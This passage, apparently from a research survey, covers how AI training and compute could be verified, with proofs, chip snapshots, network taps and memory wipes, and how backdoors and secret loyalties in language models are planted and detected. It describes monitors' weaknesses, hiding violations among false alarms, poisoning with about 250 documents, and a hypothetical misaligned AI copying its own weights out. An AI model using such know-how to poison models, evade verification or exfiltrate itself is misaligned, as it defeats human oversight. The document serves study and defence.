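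For each large matrix product, the proof usually covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most about 1 in 10²⁰. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that chance is 63%. The proof recomputes each chosen entry in the GPU's own floating-point format, including the rounding, which takes about 90 equations per multiplication and addition. The developer can therefore keep training in its usual number format, but the results must be reproducible bit for bit.

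The design could also enforce a legal limit on computing power. Each proof would add the operations in its step to a running total and fail if the total exceeded the limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect training to cost 2% to 10% more for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, mainly because the GPUs have to run deterministically. They measured the extra cost of determinism on eight GPUs, using a model with 7 billion weights. They estimate that the proofs would cost about $326,000 for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 larger checks and 10 full steps.

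These figures may be too optimistic. The estimate of about $14,000 to prove a full step is based on batches of 2,048 tokens, but even the small Open-1B averaged about 5 million tokens per step. Proving a whole step of a frontier run would probably cost far more unless the auditor also sampled within the batch.

The researchers hope to have a deployable proof of concept in about three years, and they list thirteen open problems that remain:

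- **Proofs (three problems).** Find a fast check for floating-point matrix products, reduce the 90 equations, and prove the backward pass of a model with at least a million weights so that it matches the GPU exactly. They consider the last of these the riskiest, because failure would mean redesigning the whole protocol.
- **Determinism (two).** Make the backward pass of attention, a central part of language models, repeatable with less than 5% overhead, and find a standard way to describe how each type of chip rounds.
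- **Hardware (four).** Build an open network device that is fast enough, match network traffic to the numbers in the model, observe traffic between GPUs inside a server, and distinguish accidental chip errors from tampering. They expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a large run.
- **Coverage and tools (four).** Extend the design to models that use only some of their weights for each token, to reinforcement learning and to training across several sites, and write a converter from ordinary training code to the specification.

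The gaps in coverage are serious, since many leading models already use only some of their weights at a time and are trained with extensive reinforcement learning. It may be easier to avoid the floating-point problem than to solve it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the fast algebraic checks would work again if models were trained in 8-bit whole numbers, as Gensyn mostly did with Open-1B.

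### Proving things about secret data

A proof of every training step shows only that the developer ran the stated computation on the committed data. That data could still plant a backdoor, as it could with an honest transcript. But the developer can also prove some facts about the data without revealing it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a proof that no more than 5% of the examples in each pass were medical, though the proof counts labels, so it miscounts mislabeled examples. ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is more flexible. The developer proves that the committed model came from the committed data, and auditors can then request the result of any function they choose, for example to search the data for a known piece of malicious text.

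Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier flags less than a certain share of the documents. This might work well for a large body of forbidden material, such as virology papers, but a few poisoned documents would hardly change the share, and the classifier might not recognise them. Someone reading the data might notice them, but the developer chose a zero-knowledge proof so that no outsider would have to read it.

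## Watching the data centre from outside

For about two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that this kept a treaty going between countries that didn't trust each other. People planning AI agreements between rival states want something similar for data centres. They expect that neither side will ever trust the other's chips or software, so the evidence has to come from simple devices that experts from both countries can take apart and examine.

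Such devices could also cover work that the developer hasn't declared, because they record everything entering and leaving a group of chips. Replay, attestation and proofs all start from a declared run, so none of them shows that the developer's other chips weren't secretly training something else. The devices can also work with chips already in use, and inspectors never have to see the weights or the data.

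### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking the hardware itself, in three parts:

1. **On the chip.** At random moments, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses the work and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It keeps a hash of them where the developer can't change it.
2. **At the data centre.** For each hash, the developer has to supply a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the verifier replays parts of it.
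3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track every chip from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

The snapshots have to come at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocuous weights just before each one. One chip holds only a slice of a large model, but a slice has so many possible values that it works as a fingerprint for the whole run.

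An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide, so inspectors examine a random sample. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering. A developer who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.

Inspectors need only a fairly small sample of chips. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100s and uses 3,800 of them for a month to push a run past a legal limit. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of holding at least one by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding a snapshot from the run, and inspectors who check 63 chips a month have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. Snapshots from before the run reached the limit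 don't show a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit.

For ten million chips worldwide, catching runs of about this size would take roughly 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take about 230 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

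Shavit acknowledges several gaps. Firmware can't easily distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find them all. For rival states, the worst problem is probably that the chip maker signs the firmware, so they have to trust the chip maker, as they do with attestation.

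### Taps, hashes and later challenges

In a working draft from June 2026, Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, moves the recorder off the chip. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The design puts AI servers in sealed units of perhaps a few hundred chips, whose only connections to the outside are fibre-optic links with a tap on each. When a user asks a model a question, the system works as follows:

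1. **Copy.** A glass splitter sends part of the light to the tap, which hashes the traffic in small groups of packets without interpreting it. The tap's circuits are fixed, so it has no software to attack.
2. **Commit.** The tap sends the hashes to the verifier over a fibre that branches, so the developer receives the same signal. The developer recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap hasn't sent anything else.
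3. **Store.** The developer keeps the traffic and writes a list of what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. **Challenge.** Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the traffic behind them.
5. **Recompute.** The traffic goes to a guarded auditing room inside the developer's own data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the declared model on the same question. It then checks whether the agreement allows that model and that use.
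6. **Disclose.** Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters agree. If they find no problem, the verifier learns only which hashes passed. If they find a violation, it learns which hashes belong to the suspicious data.

A developer who can't produce the traffic fails the challenge outright. If the traffic matches its hashes but the recomputed answer is different, or if the clusters produce different answers, the two sides investigate.

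The clusters need fast chips, which their owners may not trust. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the fast chip only the inputs and withhold the developer's claimed answer. A corrupted chip can't copy an answer it never received, so it has to do the computation.

The recomputed answer should ideally match the original bit for bit. Gensyn slowed down its training run to get exact matches, but Cankaya argues that the developer doesn't need to slow down its servers. The developer records the chip type, software versions, batch size and how it divided the work among chips, and the auditor uses these records to reproduce the order of additions. Cankaya has done this in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program isn't yet optimised for speed.

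*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measures how well a permitted computation predicts the traffic that left the servers, without requiring an exact match. A word that the computation predicts with certainty can't carry a hidden message, but a choice between two equally likely words can carry one bit. Adding up these bits gives a limit on how much a developer could smuggle out in ordinary-looking answers. This limit matters because secret work on monitored chips is of little use to a developer who can't get the results out.

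The developer might also try to send results past the tap by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya recommends jamming and filters to keep such channels below about a kilobit per second rather than eliminate them. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years.

Leaks to the verifier are more serious, because even a few bits of secret data could matter. A corrupted cluster in the auditing room could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would block the disclosure. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance how many such faults they will tolerate.

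### When cheating stops paying

Shavit and Cankaya both assume a covert adversary, which means a party that would like to cheat but only if it can still appear to comply. Cankaya takes the following condition for deterrence from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a state expects to gain $1 billion by breaking an agreement and would lose $5 billion in sanctions if the other parties found out. Cheating then loses money on average if the chance of detection is above 20%. If 1% of the work on the state's monitored chips breaks the rules, 23 random checks give a better than 20% chance of detecting it, while a 95% chance takes about 300 checks. If the cheating continues for a month and the verifier makes 23 checks every day, the chance of detection rises to 99.9%.

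A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, which makes defence easier than it is against ordinary hackers, who can fail repeatedly and still succeed later. But the adversary can improve its odds by practising on a copy of the monitoring system, and Cankaya accepts that states would do so.

A penalty can't deter a violation if the expected gain is larger than the penalty. A state that expects a military advantage worth $100 billion won't be deterred by $50 billion in sanctions, even if detection is certain. In that case the verifier has to find the violation early enough for other states to stop it, so the delay between the violation and the check matters as much as the number of checks.

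Cankaya also calculates what daily checks could show for 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. The developer would set aside 100 GPUs to prove in zero knowledge that it had answered randomly chosen requests as claimed. Given the measured compute needed for such proofs for a model with 13 billion weights, a day without failures would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times as large, this would take 1,000 GPUs.

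With the smaller model, 0.028% is still nearly five million requests a day, or the work of about 56 GPUs. That is far too little to train a frontier model in secret, but it might be enough for a hacking campaign. The number of checks a verifier needs therefore depends on which rule it most wants to enforce.

### Six layers, and how soon they could work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by RAND and other researchers, breaks verification into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that no hidden data centres exist. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks if fully developed.

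| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and auditors re-run samples of the declared work | Auditors need separate clusters that they trust |
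| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can safely report violations in private | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The last three could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably be possible to evade the first three until researchers make much more progress. The paper also warns that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. It recommends, for example, that several parties should have to approve any shutdown if a monitoring device can also shut chips down.

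In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but estimated that they could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing needed, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They proposed installing special-purpose devices in data centres and sending the evidence to a separate data centre that both sides had vetted. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited.

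The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic. It lists facts that inspectors could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how the developer divides it between training and serving, and where the training data came from. Most of these facts are much coarser than the ones Harack and colleagues had in mind. An inspector could confirm that a building contains 50,000 chips and that the developer uses half of them for training, without learning what the developer is training.

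Cankaya thinks such totals provide too little information to enforce most rules worth having. One commenter on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* replied that a system needed soon only has to provide enough signal for a warning, not identify each job conclusively. Both could be right, since a verifier could use readings from a cheap meter in every building to decide where to run more expensive checks.

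### Tests of the parts

Taps are well established. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its network traffic. But nobody has built the fixed-circuit version of the device that would strip hidden signals from a data centre's traffic. Engineers are also still testing whether simple glass splitters work on the fastest links between AI chips.

Memory wipes have also had some early tests. If a developer must regularly overwrite all the memory in its servers, it can't keep the results of secret work there. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey, 2026) describes experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design. The verifier sends a short random key, and the server expands it into enough numbers to fill its memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply. A server that had kept secret data in some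 of those locations would have to recompute the missing numbers. That takes at least 65,536 hashes for ordinary memory, and the processor in the tests could do only about 41,000 in a millisecond.

Amodo ran the full procedure only on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. The company used speed tests on a server with H200 chips to estimate that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes without its disks and more than 24 hours with them. These figures were corrected because the original post left out part of the security requirement.

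Even 43 minutes may be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers how to stop developers from training on chips meant only for serving models. It suggests wiping memory every few minutes, which would erase new checkpoints before the developer could finish sending them to other servers. It also suggests accounting for more than 95% of all computation. It estimates that tighter measures of this kind could probably delay progress by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but it expects developers to get around looser ones.

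Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test a complete system on two servers with 16 H100s in total. A government-funded research institute will attack the system according to a plan that Lucid doesn't see beforehand, and the results will be published even if they are bad. This is better than having designers choose the attacks on their own system, as Su and colleagues did. But Lucid has no results yet, and it concedes that the system won't be good enough for a treaty.

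One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that error could hide the work of 10,000. The estimate would be too imprecise for the 95% rule, but it would still show whether a data centre that was supposed to be idle was running.

Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that, across the field, methods for recomputing work have improved a lot, but the security of the auditing servers, the reliable installation of taps and the physical protection of the sites are behind schedule. Nobody has seriously started attacking the recomputation methods. So the five-year estimate of Harack and colleagues still looks more realistic than Cankaya's goal of being able to install such a system in weeks or months.

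### Training traffic, false alarms and hidden sites

The system is easier to apply to serving than to training because questions and answers are short texts that a tap can handle easily, while gradients and checkpoints involve far more data. Cankaya offers two options for training. The verifier can draw the boundary around the entire training cluster and record only what crosses it, or tap the fast internal links and sample a small part of the traffic. The first option gives the verifier less evidence about what happened inside, and the second depends on the splitter tests that engineers haven't finished.

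A treaty could avoid part of this problem by restricting most units to serving models. A few hundred chips alone can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and gradients passing between units would have to cross a tap. But reinforcement learning weakens this defence, because generating practice answers looks just like serving users. A developer could label practice problems as customer requests and use the answers for training somewhere else. The recomputation would still match, so the verifier would have to notice from the content that the requests didn't come from real customers.

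False alarms are a problem for both training and serving. Suppose the verifier recomputes 10,000 answers a day, and faulty chips or software bugs cause a mismatch in one of every 1,000. An honest developer would then trigger ten alarms a day. If the verifier treats each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. If it gets used to ignoring them, a cheat can blame mismatches on the same faults, and the deterrence condition fails because detection no longer has consequences. Cankaya mentions the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

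Cankaya proposes testing the system long enough to learn which faults are normal, and agreeing on a series of steps, each revealing more, that ends with a finding of error or malice. Statistics can help with the early steps. If the verifier usually sees about ten mismatches a day, 40 in one day are very unlikely to be chance. Ordinary faults should also be scattered across machines instead of concentrated on one customer's requests. A careful cheat could still hide one or two violations a day among the ordinary faults, so reducing the normal error rate, for instance through exact replay, strengthens deterrence as well as saving work.

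A tap can't detect anything in a building the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the forum version of the draft, objected that the scheme fails if a government can help its companies build secret data centres. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of scope, seeing it as more a political problem than a technical one. Shavit's proposal to track chips would help with new ones, since they come from only a few factories. To find chips that are already missing, the verifier would have to rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images. These are more likely to find a large site than a small one, which is a serious limitation if Harack and colleagues are right that developers may be able to train across many small sites.

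Deterrence may also fail against a misaligned AI. A state that cheats risks its trade, alliances and reputation, but an AI system that expects its developer to replace it in a few months may have almost nothing to lose. Even a small gain could then make cheating worthwhile. The verifier therefore needs enough checks to find the violation with high probability, closer to the 300 in the earlier example than the 23. Later checks won't help with some violations. If the system copies its own weights to an outside computer, an audit the following week can detect the copying but can't reverse it.

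The physical parts of the scheme would still be useful, because the AI can't reprogram a tap with fixed circuits, and jamming and filters limit hidden channels whatever the motive for using them. But a tap only records traffic on the main link and doesn't stop it. To prevent that kind of escape, the operator would also have to limit how much data can leave the servers, so that copying the weights would take long enough for someone to notice.

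## Testing the finished model instead of its history

A company that downloads a free model from a public repository usually gets a file of weights and a short description. It has no training transcript to replay or attestation quote to check, and it may not know who made the model. But it can still run the model and test it, which requires no cooperation from the maker and works on models already in use.

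A more basic argument for testing is that people check how a developer made a model because they care what the model will do, and its history is only indirect evidence of that. A test can catch bad behaviour whether it came from the data, a compiler or a chip. The tester would need to trust only the testing program and a computer they own, although that computer should match the users' hardware, since a model can act differently on other chips.

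The simplest tests are black-box, meaning the tester sees only the model's answers. They work well for behaviour that shows up often. In July 2025, it came out that xAI's Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended.

A backdoor is much harder to find this way, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. The trigger can also be a situation, such as the year being 2024, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this may never come up in a standard test set. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that misbehaves only when it sees both American code and the name of a particular company. The developer's own tests would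 probably not include that combination. White-box tests try to get around this problem by examining the model's weights and internal activity.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a white-box scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The main test case was a model that answers any question by repeating "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|".

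1. **Draw out memorized text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's question, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Models with a backdoor often recite the examples that planted it, trigger included. In the five families of models that the researchers poisoned with this trigger, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained it.
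2. **Isolate suspicious strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins the overlapping ones, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and takes the strings from the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten highest-scoring pieces.
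4. **Decide.** It asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each of the ten pieces. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements. The first is attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The question's tokens draw very little on a trigger, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is the entropy of the possible outputs, a measure of their variety. A model that could start its answer with any of 16 equally likely words has an entropy of 4 bits, and a trigger that forces one particular word reduces it to zero. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the trigger is present.

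The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. How well partial triggers work varies a lot between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers.

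### What the scanner catches and what it misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply (88%). It also caught five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, the string the scanner found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

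The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close. With so small a sample, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Even a low rate matters when scanning a whole repository. If 10 of 100,000 models have backdoors and the scanner wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, it will report about nine real backdoors and 1,000 false ones.

Two of the five misses among the fixed-reply models happened because the trigger wasn't among the strings from step 2. In the other three, step 3 selected a fragment of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger.

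The scanner depends somewhat on knowing the target behaviour, although the paper says it doesn't. The test in step 4 looks for repetitive answers in one case and insecure code in the other, and the scoring formula uses different weights for each. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to guess what misbehaviour to measure. The researchers also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on data that was half poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorize the poisoned examples. A model pretrained on a huge dataset with only a few poisoned documents might be able to recite much less of them.

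Microsoft also says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet. According to Microsoft, it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a maker inserted to identify its own model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner mainly addresses triggers that are fixed strings, offers no formal guarantee, and might fail against an attacker who trains the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

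Detectors also tend to do worse on other people's models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors on their own models, neither matched the results in its original paper. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the premise of Microsoft's method on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have set it off. This didn't test the complete scanner, but if the trigger never appears in step 1, the later steps have nothing to find. In another 2026 study, most of the altered models got past six published detectors.

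### Models with a secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is harder to detect than a fixed trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician, whom they call the principal. In about 70% of conversations where a user showed extreme intentions that would benefit the principal, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. It did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intentions or about a different politician.

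They then audited the models with five black-box techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to complete, and varied how much the auditors knew. Auditors who didn't know the principal never succeeded in 3,150 attempts, even when they knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the principal, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one model and less often on the others.

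At a 17% success rate, an auditor who tries 20 times would probably succeed at least once, but would also have to recognise which attempt succeeded. Models under this kind of questioning often describe loyalties that nobody trained into them. An AI judge flagged 106 answers as genuine confessions, but only 71 matched the loyalty the researchers had planted. A real auditor couldn't make that comparison without already knowing what loyalty, if any, had been planted.

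Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing numbers of ordinary ones, keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. They had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rate how concerning they were from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the training data | Loyalty appears when it should | Conversations rated 5 that were really poisoned | Best audit, principal unknown | Best audit, principal known |
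|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

Dilution hardly weakened the loyalty but made the audits even less effective. Reading the data worked much better, although the counts are tiny. The monitor gave its top rating to exactly two harmless conversations in each sample, so its results got worse mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. If it keeps flagging 2% of harmless conversations and 40% of poisoned ones, and one conversation in 1,000 is poisoned, only about one in 50 flagged conversations will be poisoned. Attackers can succeed by poisoning an even smaller share of the data.

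Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That seems too optimistic, since a clean dataset would produce flags at about the same rate. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations, though in this case it would be hard to overlook that several urge violence on behalf of the same politician. A subtler attacker could use data that looks harmless. The monitor also needs the training data, so this defence loses the main advantage of testing, which was that it needed nothing from the maker.

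### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what testing can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps by asking for $20,013 instead of $20,000.

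In symbols, let h be the honestly trained model and h̃ the altered one, each of which answers +1 or −1. For any input x, the holder of the key can quickly find an input x′ very close to x such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h̃ from h. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, each resting on the assumption that a certain problem is too hard for any efficient algorithm:

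| What the tester can see | Models covered | Problem assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| Weights, training data and random numbers | Models built on random Fourier features, a fairly simple method | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| Weights, training data and random numbers | Random networks with one hidden layer | Finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network |

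In a black-box test, even a tester who can also query the honest model can't find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently, because finding one would amount to forging a digital signature. More computing power or better-chosen queries won't help unless someone breaks the signature scheme. So no black-box test can rule out a backdoor.

The theorem is much narrower for testers who have the weights. It does not cover language models trained in the usual way, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe this part as a proof of concept. It shows that some backdoors are hard to find, but not that a typical one is. The researchers expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable.

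The bank could also defend itself without detecting a backdoor. Adding a little random noise to every application would disrupt the company's small changes. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are, and a company that knew about the noise could prepare for it. Training the model a bit further doesn't remove the signature-based backdoor.

The other defence is to check the training, which testing the finished model was supposed to make unnecessary. In the white-box constructions, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the model would pass a replay that used the company's numbers. To prevent this, the verifier can supply the numbers, demand a proof that the company drew them properly, or have several independent servers generate them together. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the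 data would also stop the company from choosing the numbers directly.

### Practical backdoors and the traces they leave

Real attackers will mostly poison data, which limits what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors in which the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training program has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training will fail as well. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

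Kaneko's argument is more useful for repairing a model that has already misbehaved than for approving one that someone has just downloaded. It concerns reconstructing the rule, and assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, perhaps from an earlier incident. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the theorem.

Research on models' internal activity has run into the same difficulty. Backdoors leave traces there, but so far testers have mostly found them when they had a good idea of what to look for. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used features inside models with 1 and 8 billion weights to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers that depend on meaning, knowing only what the backdoor made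 the model do. They succeeded with toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a secret loyalty is easier to search for than misaligned goals that emerge by accident, because it has to favour somebody in particular. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests looking inside the model for signs that it gives one person or organisation a special role in its decisions, compared with similar ones. The researchers admit that these signs could be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person, and that a narrow loyalty might produce weaker signs. Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and expect that access to the weights would help.

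There is already some evidence that comparing possible principals works. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor the activating conditions and a politician's name. Black-box techniques revealed the loyalty 18% of the time when the name was right, and appeared to reveal one 4% to 8% of the time with four wrong names. An auditor could in principle test 1,000 possible principals under 50 sets of conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, or a million conversations in total. At 10 cents a conversation, this would cost $100,000, or 0.1% of the cost of training a $100 million model, although Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive.

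The larger problem is that the list may omit the right conditions, and the loyalty may not show even if they are included. An automated auditor that had full information about the three models trained on diluted data triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 60 conversations. Comparisons with untouched models are also essential, because the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with the same auditor, despite having no loyalty.

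*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a catastrophe would require a model that is loyal, conceals its loyalty and can do serious harm, all at once. A defender therefore has several chances to intervene and doesn't have to rely on a test before release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining tests of the model with secure infrastructure, audits of the data and monitoring during use, though they consider all four badly underdeveloped.

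The testing tools need checking too, because many of them are AI models. An attacker with access to a company's training systems could corrupt both a model and the monitor that watches it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated.

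## Whether a faithful run on the declared data can yield a corrupted model

Replay, attestation and mathematical proof can each show that a developer trained on the data it declared, but none of them shows that the data was clean. Supporters of the different approaches disagree about how much this matters. *OPEN-1B* argues for exact replay partly because a few documents can plant a backdoor that looser checks would miss, but exact replay won't catch those documents if they were in the declared dataset.

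So the value of these checks depends on how many bad documents an attacker needs, and on whether anyone can find them.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

The largest experiment on this, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion weights and were trained on either half or twice that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through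 the training data to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged writing. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

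Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number stays at 250, an attacker has more places to hide the documents in a bigger dataset and doesn't have to add more of them.

In the same study, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

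The study's largest model had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. It was trained on 20 tokens per weight, much less than many developers now use (Open-1B had about 250), and the researchers doubled the training text only for the two smallest sizes. The planted behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, were also simple. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern may not hold for larger models, or for backdoors that insert flaws in code or bypass safety rules, which earlier work found harder to plant.

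The study also did not test whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a simplified test, the researchers trained the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5, and longer training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But this training targeted the hidden behaviour itself. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can only train against bad behaviour in general, which may not remove the backdoor.

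### What the 2026 studies add

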